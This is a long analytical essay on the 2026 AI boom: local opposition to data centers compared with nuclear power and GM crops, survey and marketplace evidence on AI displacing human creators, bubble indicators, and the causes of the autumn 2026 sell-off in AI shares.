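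Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organize the campaign in Upper Sandusky, doesn't oppose AI in general. She thinks fairer deals from the start would have met less opposition. If many opponents agree with her, early and enforceable payments could work much better than pledges made after a lost election. Perry's financial guarantees are a promising model because residents don't have to trust the company.

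Companies can also build elsewhere. They already compare many sites before choosing one, and they can train AI models almost anywhere with enough power. Moving works less well for services that need a fast connection to a big city. It also gets harder as more places refuse, because projects concentrate in the remaining places and attract more opposition there.

### Nuclear power

New orders for nuclear reactors in the United States had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 in the next four years combined, and they later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. These dates don't fit the common belief that protesters stopped nuclear power after the accident, a success that opponents of data centers sometimes hope to repeat.

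The main reason was that utilities no longer needed so many power plants. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it every decade. In the decade after the 1973 oil crisis, it grew by less than 3 percent a year on average. Reactors were also getting much more expensive. Those that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times the original estimates on average, and high interest rates made slow construction even more expensive.

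Opponents were partly responsible for those costs. They challenged reactors in licensing hearings and in court, and in 1971 they won a ruling that forced regulators to examine environmental effects much more thoroughly. New safety rules also made builders change their designs partway through construction. These effects are hard to separate from those of the industry's own mistakes, since many utilities began building before finishing their designs.

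But most voters weren't against nuclear power at the time. In 1976, seven states, including Ohio, voted on measures to restrict it, and all seven rejected them. Investment in nuclear power collapsed while the public still supported it, and investment in data centers has boomed even as voters reject them. Local votes are therefore a poor guide to a technology's future when demand is moving strongly in the other direction.

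Public opposition mattered more after the accident. By 1983, a utility had spent billions of dollars on the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. That year, the surrounding county concluded that it couldn't evacuate residents safely in an emergency and refused to take part in the planning that regulators required before the plant could operate commercially. The utility finished the plant, at a cost of about $6 billion, but agreed in 1989 to close it without ever operating it commercially.

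Even so, American nuclear output more than doubled between 1980 and 1990, because reactors that utilities had ordered years earlier were opening. France also kept building reactors in the 1980s despite large protests. Its national government supported the program and controlled the utility that built the reactors, so local opponents had far fewer chances to stop a project.

### Genetically modified crops

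European opponents of genetically modified crops had a much stronger claim to have stopped something. The European Union approved no new modified crops from October 1998 to May 2004. Several member governments had refused to accept more approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and tracing. Many supermarkets had already removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products because shoppers disliked them.

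In the rest of the world, planting of genetically modified crops grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, mostly in North and South America. The seed companies lost a large market but could sell to farmers elsewhere. Some investment left Europe permanently. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012, eight years after approvals resumed.

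The end of the pause changed little for European farmers. They still grow hardly any modified crops, and most of those are in Spain. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a case against the European Union at the World Trade Organization in 2006, but the ruling didn't create demand for the food or prevent governments from finding other ways to refuse it. The effects of a moratorium can last long after it formally ends, which is a reason to watch whether developers return to New York after its pause ends.

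Opposition in Europe also stopped a crop in North America. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat developed for North American farmers. Many of those farmers had asked it to, because they exported much of their wheat and feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse all their wheat. Monsanto couldn't avoid the opposition by planting somewhere else, because people objected to the product wherever it was grown.

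### When opposition ends a boom

In these cases, opposition did the most damage to investments that were already in trouble or couldn't move. American reactors had both problems, because a utility had to build near its own customers, and by the mid-1970s many of those customers didn't need the power. Modified soybeans and maize were profitable and could grow on another continent, so opposition mostly changed where they were grown. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but it makes sense that a company expecting a large profit can afford to work around opposition that would stop a company expecting hardly any.

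Data centers in 2026 seem closer to the soybean case than the reactor case, because companies still can't get enough computing and most of the biggest builders have large profits from other businesses. Refusals will probably move many projects and delay others, at some extra cost. The main uncertainty is electricity. If power connections become so scarce that only a few regions can host large data centers, opponents in those regions will have as much influence as the county around Shoreham did.

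Opposition would also become a greater threat to construction if the boom weakened for other reasons. CoreWeave and other companies that build with borrowed money have to pay interest during delays, but customers pay them only once the computers are running. A year's delay that Amazon could easily absorb could push one of them into default. If lenders also grew more cautious, some projects that now survive a local fight would be abandoned, and opponents would probably get too much of the credit.

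Statewide limits are a bigger threat than local ones, but developers would have trouble finding sites only if several more states the size of New York adopted them. Ohio's proposed amendment is therefore worth watching. Even a national ban might only send construction abroad, because someone in Ohio can use an AI model that runs in Canada without noticing a difference. The closest equivalent to Monsanto's wheat would be customers refusing anything made with AI, wherever the computers were.

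## Creator burnout, refusal and audience fatigue

If customers start refusing things made with AI, they will probably refuse creative work first, because many people care who wrote a song or drew a picture. "Slop" has become a common insult for AI-generated content made cheaply and in bulk. Talk of a revolt against slop often combines several claims that need separate evidence.

| What may be happening | What would show it | What researchers have measured |
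|---|---|---|
| Artists, writers and video makers wear out competing with AI | The same people's income and output over several years | One-off surveys, and uploads and sales on a few websites |
| People who make or promote AI content tire of it | The share still publishing a year after they started | Almost nothing |
| Creators organize to refuse AI | Contracts, court rulings and bans, and how much of the market they cover | Lawsuits, settlements and individual bans |
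| Audiences tire of slop | Listening, sales and repeat purchases | Sales of images and books, streams on one music service, and polls |

### What burnout surveys ask

Burnout was already common among online creators before ChatGPT. In a survey by the marketing companies Awin and ShareASale, 73 percent of American, British and German creators said they burned out at least sometimes, down from 87 percent in 2022 (Tubefilter, 2024). The drop doesn't prove that creators' lives improved, because these surveys miss people who have quit. If 60 of 100 creators are burned out and 20 of those 60 leave, the burnout rate among the rest falls to 50 percent.

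Three later surveys used different questions, so their results don't form a trend. The marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy commissioned one in July 2025, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *52% of content creators say they’ve experienced “burnout”* (2025). The campaign group Creators 4 Mental Health ran another, described in Net Influencer's *Content creators twice as likely to experience suicidal thoughts as general population*. Its sponsors included Opus, which sells AI video-editing software, according to Tubefilter's *In sweeping study, 89% of creators claim to lack access to specialized* (2025). The third is in the trade magazine Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026).

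| Survey | Sample | Burnout | Main causes or pressures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billion Dollar Boy (marketing agency) | 1,000 American and British creators | 52 percent had experienced it because of their career | Creative fatigue, workload and screen time, with money ranked as the most severe |
| Creators 4 Mental Health | 542 North American creators, 61 percent of them part-time | 62 percent had it sometimes or often | Unstable income and frequent changes to platforms' algorithms |
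| Creative Boom (trade magazine) | 882 creative professionals worldwide | 69 percent had it in the past year | None reported |

AI isn't among the leading causes of burnout in either survey that reports causes. In the agency's survey, 32 percent of creators recommended AI and scheduling tools to prevent it. Creators complain more about the platforms. In the Creators 4 Mental Health survey, 77 percent reported frequent algorithm changes, which can cut a video's audience overnight. These changes were also the most common barrier to growth, at 18 percent, in a July 2025 survey by the marketing firm CreatorIQ (EMARKETER's *For creators, the biggest threat to business growth isn't burnout*).

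AI could still be an indirect cause of burnout, since an illustrator who loses commissions to AI might well answer that her problem is money. When Awin asked about AI directly in *Creator Burnout and AI*, 33 percent of German influencers said it had reduced their burnout, compared with 13 percent in Britain and 11 percent in America. Among those who said AI had made burnout worse, 49 percent felt more pressure to be creative.

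Thinking about quitting is also much more common than planning to quit. In the agency's survey, 37 percent had considered leaving the profession. In Creative Boom's survey, 38 percent were considering a new job, but only 7.5 percent planned to leave the creative industry.

### Who has lost income

Surveys that ask about lost income give clearer evidence on AI. The Freelance League of Japan received 24,991 responses to an online survey of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers. About 12 percent said they had lost income to generative AI over the past year, including 2.7 percent who had lost more than half, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Some said clients had cut fees, shortened deadlines and required them to use AI. People worried about AI were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower.

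In spring 2026 the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 visual creators, and 22 percent said AI had reduced their income (Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*). The main reason was fewer orders from companies. The figure may be higher because losses are growing, or only because visual artists are more exposed than other creative workers.

American data show less damage, at least early on. Makridis (2026), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, compared artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI and found little evidence that exposure had reduced earnings through 2023. The data end only a year after ChatGPT's release, and AI has improved a great deal since.

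### What happened when AI entered the market

Records from online marketplaces are better evidence than surveys, because they show what sellers and customers did. In December 2022 a large website for stock images (ready-made pictures that businesses license) began accepting AI images, but kept them out of some categories because of legal concerns about brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared categories that admitted AI images with those that didn't, before and after the change. Other influences, such as a weak economy, should affect both groups, so comparing them helps to isolate the effect of AI.

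The number of sellers offering images made without AI on the website fell by about 23 percent. Newcomers more than replaced them, and total sales rose by 39 percent even though sales of non-AI images fell. The website labeled AI images and charged the same price for every image, so buyers weren't choosing AI unknowingly or to save money. But the number of new images rose by 78 percent, twice as fast as sales, so each image became less likely to sell. An artist could have lost much of her income there even as the website's total sales grew.

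*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a website for anime and manga art, after NovelAI released an image generator in October 2022. The generator was much better at single pictures than at drawing the same character consistently across a comic. Soon 22 percent of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of comics, so the study used comic artists as the comparison group.

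Illustrators who didn't use AI uploaded 10.1 percent fewer works than they otherwise would have, and those who linked to paid services uploaded 14.3 percent fewer. Viewers also bookmarked their work less. Uploads fell most for illustrators who drew the characters that AI users drew most, which suggests competition drove the decline. Fewer than 0.5 percent of existing creators adopted AI, so most of the competition must have come from newcomers.

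Fiction shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of titles but only 12.1 percent of sales. However, their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

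Over roughly the same period, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only 9-fold. This exaggerates how much harder it became to earn money from a book, because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. Its average book has therefore been getting older, and older books usually sell less. Counting only sales in the first 90 days after release avoids this problem. By that measure, revenue per book without AI text fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. It rose 35 percent in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI books arrived latest and were least common. This pattern is what we would expect if AI books were taking sales from human authors, though changing tastes could explain part of it.

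### The people who make and promote AI content

There is hardly any evidence on whether people who make AI content are tiring of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues found 385 authors who kept releasing AI books after their first one, and 287 of them published faster than before. That sample leaves out everyone who tried AI once and gave up. A better study would start with every author who released an AI book in, say, 2024 and count how many were still releasing them in 2026.

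Surveys by companies that sell AI tools don't fill the gap. Adobe found that 21 percent of 1,000 American business owners and marketing leaders frequently felt burned out by the demands of producing content, but they weren't necessarily using AI to produce it. In a study that YouTube commissioned, nearly two-thirds of people who post videos wanted to use AI to put themselves into content (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI*), but that interest is weak evidence that they will still use the feature a year later.

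Promoters' public enthusiasm is even less useful. Suno, a company whose software turns a written description into a song, launched a program for independent musicians in June 2026. Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) reports that the program's terms require the musicians to promote Suno and never criticize it. Their public posts wouldn't show it if they got tired of AI music.

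### Refusal often ends in a contract

Organized refusal can change who profits from AI without reducing its use. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but studios can't require it or use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit. Video game actors began a strike in 2024 and won the right to refuse to let a company make a digital copy of their voice or body.

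Bans on AI work are usually narrow. In January 2026 the music store Bandcamp banned songs made wholly or largely with AI. The Indie Game Awards withdrew its Game of the Year award from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* in December 2025 because the developers had used generative AI, but the game had already sold millions of copies. The publisher Hachette canceled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it.

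In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. Such a mark lets readers who dislike AI avoid it, so sales of marked books could be a useful measure of demand for human work. Without a mark, readers have little information about whether a book contains AI text, and none of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed this.

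Lawsuits could affect the whole industry. American authors sued Anthropic for training its models on pirated books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. That is a lot for authors but only about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A ruling that training itself broke the law would cost AI companies much more. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that AI training might be unlawful if the output floods the market for the original works, though the plaintiffs hadn't presented enough evidence of this. Studies of lost sales could therefore matter in later cases.

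The three largest record companies sued the AI music startup Suno in June 2024. Warner settled in November 2025, and in September 2026 Suno released models developed with Warner and two other music companies (Constantin, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, 2026). Universal and Sony were still suing in July 2026. More than 1,800 independent artists support separate lawsuits against Suno and its rival Udio (Reuters, *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation*, 2026). Investors seem fairly relaxed about the legal risk, since they more than doubled Suno's valuation between November 2025 and June 2026.

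Licensing payments may also make displacement worse. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents an economic model in which creators get a share of the money from AI content trained on their work. A creator whose sales have collapsed still gets this share, and it grows as AI improves and takes more sales, so she can be better off supplying training data than selling her work. If the model is right, creators could stop protesting while their sales kept falling.

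### Music: uploads, listening and paying

The French streaming service Deezer has software that detects fully AI-generated songs. In its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the company reports receiving nearly 90,000 of these songs a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

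Fraud explains how uploads can grow without listeners. Streaming services typically pay musicians from a shared pool, according to how many streams their songs get. A fraudster can upload thousands of songs and use bots to play each one a few hundred times, which attracts less attention than playing one song a million times. AI makes the songs almost free to produce. If 85 percent of the streams of AI songs are fake, real listening to them makes up about 0.15–0.45 percent of all streams, rather than 1–3 percent.

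We can also use Deezer's earlier figures to estimate how many other songs it receives. The daily counts come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, and the November share comes from Deezer (2025).

| Date | AI songs a day | Share of all uploads | Other songs a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34 percent | 97,000 |
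| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39 percent | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44 percent | 95,000 |

AI uploads grew by half in five months, while other uploads barely changed. Musicians as a group don't seem to have stopped releasing music, although some of those other uploads may be AI songs that the detection software missed. Deezer reported nearly 90,000 AI songs a day in both July and October, so growth may have stalled, or Deezer may have repeated an old figure. In July it began deleting AI songs linked to fraud and those that nobody had played for six months (PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*). If fraudsters upload less as a result, the drop won't show that the public has lost interest in AI music.

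The listening figure, 1 to 3 percent, needs just as much care. Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, so people have to find them some other way. AI bands have millions of streams on Spotify, a larger rival, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). The range is also so wide that AI's share of listening could triple and still fall within it.

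Many people listen to AI music without realizing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57 percent had at least one AI song in their playlists. One song may be a small part of a large collection, but someone liked it enough to save it.

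Stream counts also leave out what people pay to make music. Suno had 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annualized revenue in early 2026, or about $12.50 per subscriber a month. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026) describes an investor who makes songs for her son and thinks many customers make music just for their own enjoyment. Suno's users create about 7 million songs a day, nearly 80 times as many as Deezer receives from all AI tools. Most of these songs probably never reach a streaming service, so Deezer's figures are a poor measure of whether Suno's customers are satisfied.

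### Whether audiences are tiring of it

Deezer had the polling firm Ipsos survey 9,000 people in eight countries about AI music in both 2025 and 2026. The share of streaming users who would listen to a fully AI-generated song out of curiosity fell from 66 to 61 percent, and the share who wanted to filter out such songs fell from 45 to 41 percent. The first decline could be a sign of fatigue, but the second points the other way. The novelty may be wearing off. With more than 6,600 streaming users in each survey, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain either change. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits from reports that listeners want labels. Before the end of 2026, it plans to let users hide all AI songs, and the share who turn this on and leave it on will be more informative than the share who said they would like to.

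Experiments usually find that people give lower ratings to work they believe AI made. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with nearly 3,000 people. Participants valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they couldn't tell it from human art. Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers rated poems lower when told that AI rather than a person had written them, although the AI poems scored higher overall than poems by famous poets.

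Lower ratings don't always mean lower sales. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College gave more than 650 people a story written by ChatGPT and told half of them that a human wrote it. Those who believed AI had written it rated it lower, but were willing to give up just as much money to read the ending. The stock-image buyers also chose labeled AI images. But they were mostly businesses looking for article illustrations, and music fans may care much more about who made a song.

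Fans who feel close to a creator may care most about whether that creator uses AI. In August 2026, viewers of the educational YouTuber Hank Green noticed a phrase that chatbots often use and suspected him of reading an AI script. He denied this but admitted using AI for research. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) describes a fierce backlash within days. Reactions like this give other creators a reason to hide their AI use, which would make it less visible without reducing it.

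### Telling displacement from fading demand

Human creators can burn out because AI content is selling well, so burnout can rise even in a healthy boom. On its own, it is very poor evidence that the boom is ending. To learn more from it, we need to know how AI sales are changing over the same period.

| What to check | If AI is displacing people | If demand for AI content is fading |
|---|---|---|
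| Sales of human work | Fall | Stabilize or recover |
| Sales of AI content | Rise | Fall, even though platforms haven't changed their rules |
| People who sell AI content | Newcomers outnumber those who quit | More quit than join |
| Companies that had replaced artists with AI | Keep using AI, or pay artists less | Hire artists again at higher fees |
| Subscriptions to creative AI tools | Most customers renew | Cancellations exceed new subscriptions |

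The evidence through mid-2026 fits displacement much better. AI books' share of sales was still growing, and Japanese illustrators were losing orders from companies. The evidence is less clear for music, where AI songs have few genuine listeners on Deezer but Suno has millions of paying customers.

Even a collapse in demand for AI art, books and music would reduce the AI industry's revenue only slightly. Even if Suno's revenue had doubled since early 2026, it would be less than half a percent of the $131 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic take in. The engineering teams that dominate AI spending in Ramp's data have little reason to spend less because the public dislikes AI songs.

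## Combining the signals: the sell-off of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI shares fell steeply and lenders grew more cautious, but companies spent record sums on data centers and more people used AI than ever. The result of counting good and bad signs depends on which signs are chosen. It is much more useful to compare how often each sign appears before a crash with how often it appears when no crash follows.

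### Azhar's five gauges

The technology analyst Azeem Azhar built a dashboard for this problem and explained it in his newsletter, Exponential View (2025). The dashboard has five gauges, each of which can be green, amber or red. The table gives his readings from September 2025 and those in *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025) from that November.

| Gauge | What it measures | Warning level or comparison | September 2025 | November 2025 |
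|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | AI investment as a share of US GDP | Amber above 1 percent, red above 2 percent | Green (0.9 percent) | Green |
| Industry strain | AI investment divided by AI revenue | Just under 4 in the telecom boom | Amber (about 6) | Red |
| Revenue momentum | How long AI revenue takes to double | About 3.5 years for American railways before the 1873 crash | Green (about 1 year) | Green |
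| Valuation heat | Price-earnings ratios | 50 to 60 would look "frothy" | Green (32 for the Nasdaq) | Amber |
| Funding quality | Who provides the money and on what terms | Companies' own cash covers less than a quarter of investment | Green, with some worries | Amber |

In September 2025 Azhar's rule of thumb was that two red gauges meant a bubble. By November, two meant only caution, and a bubble required three. He may have had good reasons, but he relaxed the rule around the time the first gauge turned red. His account of past bubbles changed too. In the September essay he gave two red gauges each for the telecom and dot-com crashes, but in early 2026 he wrote in *Markets & Investment* that at least three had been red before every bubble he had studied.

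By then he saw no red gauges and two amber ones. Industry strain had fallen from 6.1 to 4.7, and he expected it to drop below 3 by the second quarter. He said he would worry if it climbed back toward 6.

Estimates for late 2026 depend on which spending we count. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) puts the capital spending of four technology giants at 2.44 percent of American GDP, which would turn economic strain red. But some of that money goes abroad. If 70 percent stays in the United States, as Azhar assumed for data centers, the figure falls to 1.7 percent, which is amber. Both figures leave out Oracle, CoreWeave and every other builder.

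Industry strain is just as hard to measure. Dividing the hyperscalers' planned spending of about $730 billion by OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue of $131 billion gives 5.6, close to the level that was red in 2025. Azhar counts much more revenue, so his figure would be lower. Valuation heat has probably improved since October, but only because prices fell, so a crash would make this gauge look safer even as investors lost money.

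So there could be anywhere from zero to two red gauges. Zero means a boom under both versions of Azhar's rule, while two means caution under the current version and a bubble under the original. The gauges are a useful checklist, but the number of reds deserves little weight.

### Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, business scholars at the University of Maryland, compared a broader sample of 88 technologies over about 150 years, including many that never had a bubble. They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely.

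Bubbles are more likely when it's unclear how a technology will make money and for whom. They are also more likely when investors can buy pure-play companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on that technology. Buying CoreWeave shares is almost purely a bet on AI, whereas Amazon shares also include a stake in a huge retail business. The other two conditions are an influx of novice investors, who haven't lived through a bust, and a persuasive story about how the technology will change the world.

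AI clearly meets three of the four. Nobody knows which companies will keep the profits, the story is very big, and there are plenty of pure plays. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) lists two traits that AI shares with past busts, which are pure-play shares and a reliance on outside money, much of it borrowed.

The evidence on novices is thinner. Cahn (2026) recalls in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that in June people bragged at dinner parties about owning memory-chip companies. That sounds like a mania, but Silicon Valley dinner guests aren't typical novices.

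These conditions help to predict which technologies will have bubbles, but they are nearly useless for predicting when a bubble will end. In 2023, AI already had the uncertainty, the story and at least one near pure play, Nvidia. Nvidia's shares rose 1,722 percent in the four years to their October 2026 record, according to the Associated Press's *Drop for Nvidia's stock weighs on US market after Huang's resignation* (2026). Azhar's gauges can change from month to month, so they are more likely to detect a turn, but he set their levels from only a few famous crashes.

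### How much an alarm should change a forecast

As a made-up example, suppose that 20 of every 100 years come just before a crash, and that an alarm sounds in 80 percent of those years and 30 percent of the others.

The alarm sounds in 16 of the 20 years before a crash and in 24 of the other 80. A crash therefore follows 16 of the 40 alarms, so an alarm should raise our estimate of the chance of a crash from 20 to 40 percent. Although the alarm sounds before four out of five crashes, it is wrong more often than right because ordinary years are so much more common. When it doesn't sound, our estimate should fall to about 7 percent, since a crash follows only 4 of those 60 years.

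A shortcut makes it easier to combine several signs:

new odds = old odds × (share of crashes that the sign precedes / share of other years in which it appears)

The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The alarm multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which gives 0.67, a 40 percent chance. A sign equally common in both kinds of year multiplies the odds by 1, so it should not change the estimate, however dramatic it is.

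If a second alarm has the same record as the first and is independent of it, hearing both raises the chance to 64 percent. But if the second alarm is just a loudspeaker wired to the first, it will sound whenever the first one does, so the chance should stay at 40 percent. Many real signals partly depend on each other in this way. CoreWeave's share price, its bond yield and the cost of insuring its debt all reflect investors' worries about one company, so treating them as three independent alarms would badly exaggerate the danger.

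Azhar's gauges also overlap. If AI revenue stalled, revenue momentum and industry strain would both get worse, so a simple count could show two red gauges for one problem.

Public warnings have the same weakness. Huxiu counted 58 warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organizations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. These institutions look at the same data and read each other's reports, so their warnings are much weaker evidence than 58 independent judgments would be.

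Economists at Cambridge and London Business School have tried to turn warnings like these into a probability. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that they used language models to score articles from 170 years of The Economist for signs of speculation. Their index put the chance of an AI bubble at 97 percent in September 2026, compared with its reading of 94 percent before the dot-com crash.

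That was good timing, since the Nasdaq peaked the next month. But the researchers also found that the press often "cries wolf". An index like this can account for false alarms only by learning from past bubbles, and 170 years include too few to support a figure as precise as 97 percent. The index also can't show whether a bubble is about to burst, because it estimates only whether one exists.

The starting odds matter as much as the alarms. Warren and Gildea studied about 200 technology booms over three centuries that needed a physical buildout, and report that three in four ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. The three-in-four figure is a long-run one, so it can't simply replace the 20 percent in the example. If the risk of a bust were the same in each of ten years, a 75 percent chance of a bust over the whole period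 would mean only about a 13 percent chance in any one year.

### From the October record to the December drop

The Nasdaq set a record on October 6, 2026. A week later the investor Ruchir Sharma argued in Foreign Affairs that rising interest rates in the bond market could burst the AI bubble, according to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). The next day, a high inflation figure pushed up the yield on ten-year US government bonds, and CoreWeave's bonds fell.

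Democrats gained seven Senate seats, at least 39 House seats and five governorships in the November 3 midterm elections, and local voters approved nearly every proposed restriction on data centers. Reuters' *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks* (2026) reports that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had pledged to halt new data center construction there.

Investors seemed pleased at first. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose 3 percent on November 4, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Overnight, share prices fell sharply in South Korea and Taiwan. On November 5 the Nasdaq lost 5.56 percent, its biggest drop in 19 months, and chip shares fell 12.25 percent.

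Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned on November 12. The board had been investigating him over a relationship that raised security concerns, and some of the company's most advanced chips had ended up in China. The shares had already fallen 27 percent from their October record, and they dropped almost another 10 percent that morning.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion. Kass (2026), in *Daily Diary*, quotes a commentator who called it the largest sum any company had raised by going public. The next day the Nasdaq-100 briefly fell to more than 20 percent below its high. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing over the coming month, jumped 30 percent to 37. That level implies typical daily moves of more than 2 percent.

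AI shares rallied in late November. The wider market was still up for the week on December 3, when senators questioned Huang, who had by then returned as chief executive. But on December 4, after news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, the Nasdaq fell 2.37 percent to 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

The late November rally is weak evidence that the worst is over, because strong rallies are common both in long slumps and at the start of recoveries. During the dot-com collapse, the Nasdaq rose by more than 30 percent three times before it reached its low.

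Anthropic's listing is more interesting. In February, the fund manager Owen Lamont told Fortune (2026) that AI was not a bubble "yet", because in a bubble he would expect company insiders to rush to sell overpriced shares to the public. Anthropic's sale fits that description, but it is only one sale, even if it is the largest ever, and the company needed money for its huge computing commitments whatever its shares were worth. A dozen large AI listings within a few months would be a much stronger warning.

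### Testing the rival causes

Journalists named a cause for each of these falls within hours. Their explanations deserve some suspicion, because there is always some news to blame. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1989) found that many of the largest daily moves in the American market since the Second World War had no obvious cause in that day's news.

A fairer way to test an explanation is to ask which companies should have lost most if it were true. The November 12 figures below are from the first minutes of trading, and most of the other company figures are also from before the close.

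| | November 5: two days after the election | November 12: Huang resigns | December 4: OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Down 9 percent | Down 10 percent | Down 8 percent |
| AMD, a rival chipmaker | Down 15 percent | Up 2 percent | Down 8 percent |
| Broadcom, a chip designer | | Up 5 percent | Down 8 percent |
| CoreWeave | | Down 11 percent | Down 12 percent |
| Nasdaq | Down 5.6 percent | Down 0.9 percent | Down 2.4 percent |

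**Nvidia's scandal** explains the market's moves on the morning of November 12 well, but it can't explain those of November 5. If investors were worried only about Nvidia, its competitors should have gained. AMD and Broadcom both rose on November 12. CoreWeave fell, but it depends on Nvidia for chips and some of its financial support. On November 5, however, AMD lost more than Nvidia did.

December 4 is harder to interpret because Semafor reported that Nvidia was expected to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The news probably hurt Nvidia's shares, but it doesn't explain why Broadcom and AMD fell just as far.

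**Limits on data centers.** Most news coverage attributed the November 5 rout to the election. For example, *Fears about an AI crackdown after midterms sparks a $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026) describes fears that Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centers. *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (The Irish Times, 2026) also links a record fall in Taiwan's share index to uncertainty about American data center policy. The fall was a record in points, and such records are easier to break when an index is already high.

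The best evidence for this explanation comes from the day before the sell-off. On November 4, while most shares were rising, the power company Vistra fell 14 percent and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, fell 13 percent. Nvidia lost only 3 percent, and several of the biggest technology companies gained. This is roughly what we would expect if investors foresaw fewer new data centers. Suppliers would lose orders, while companies that already owned data centers could charge more for scarce computing power and might spend less on building.

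Fear of limits on data centers was probably the main cause of the November 5 rout, but not the only one. Investors knew the election results on Wednesday, yet chip shares didn't collapse until Thursday. They may have needed a day to work out that fewer data centers also meant fewer chips, or the overnight falls in Asia may have frightened them. Disappointing earnings also played a part. Qualcomm fell 11 percent, although it mainly sells chips for phones and limits on data centers should barely affect it.

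It also can't explain how the sell-off began, because the Nasdaq had peaked four weeks before the election and CoreWeave's bonds were in trouble by mid-October.

**Interest rates.** Higher rates make future profits worth less today, especially profits that are far away, as they are for many AI companies. They also make it more expensive to borrow for new data centers. Sharma's warning and the rise in bond yields both came soon after the October peak, so rates may well have helped start the sell-off.

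Interest rates explain the later falls poorly. On December 4 the ten-year yield was about 5.02 percent, below its October high, but AI shares were much cheaper. The yield fell that day after a report that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that homebuilders, which usually do well when rates fall, gained, and that more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. If rates were the main worry, AI shares should have risen too. Rates could still do damage later, because investors saw about a 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise them the following week.

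**Doubts about revenue.** On December 4 the companies closest to OpenAI did especially badly. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, was up 15 percent in Tokyo before closing down 7 percent. Oracle, which is counting on $300 billion from OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Broadcom has a huge contract with OpenAI, which would explain why it fell with Nvidia that day after rising at Nvidia's expense three weeks earlier. It is hard to think of another cause that would hit these companies within hours of the news.

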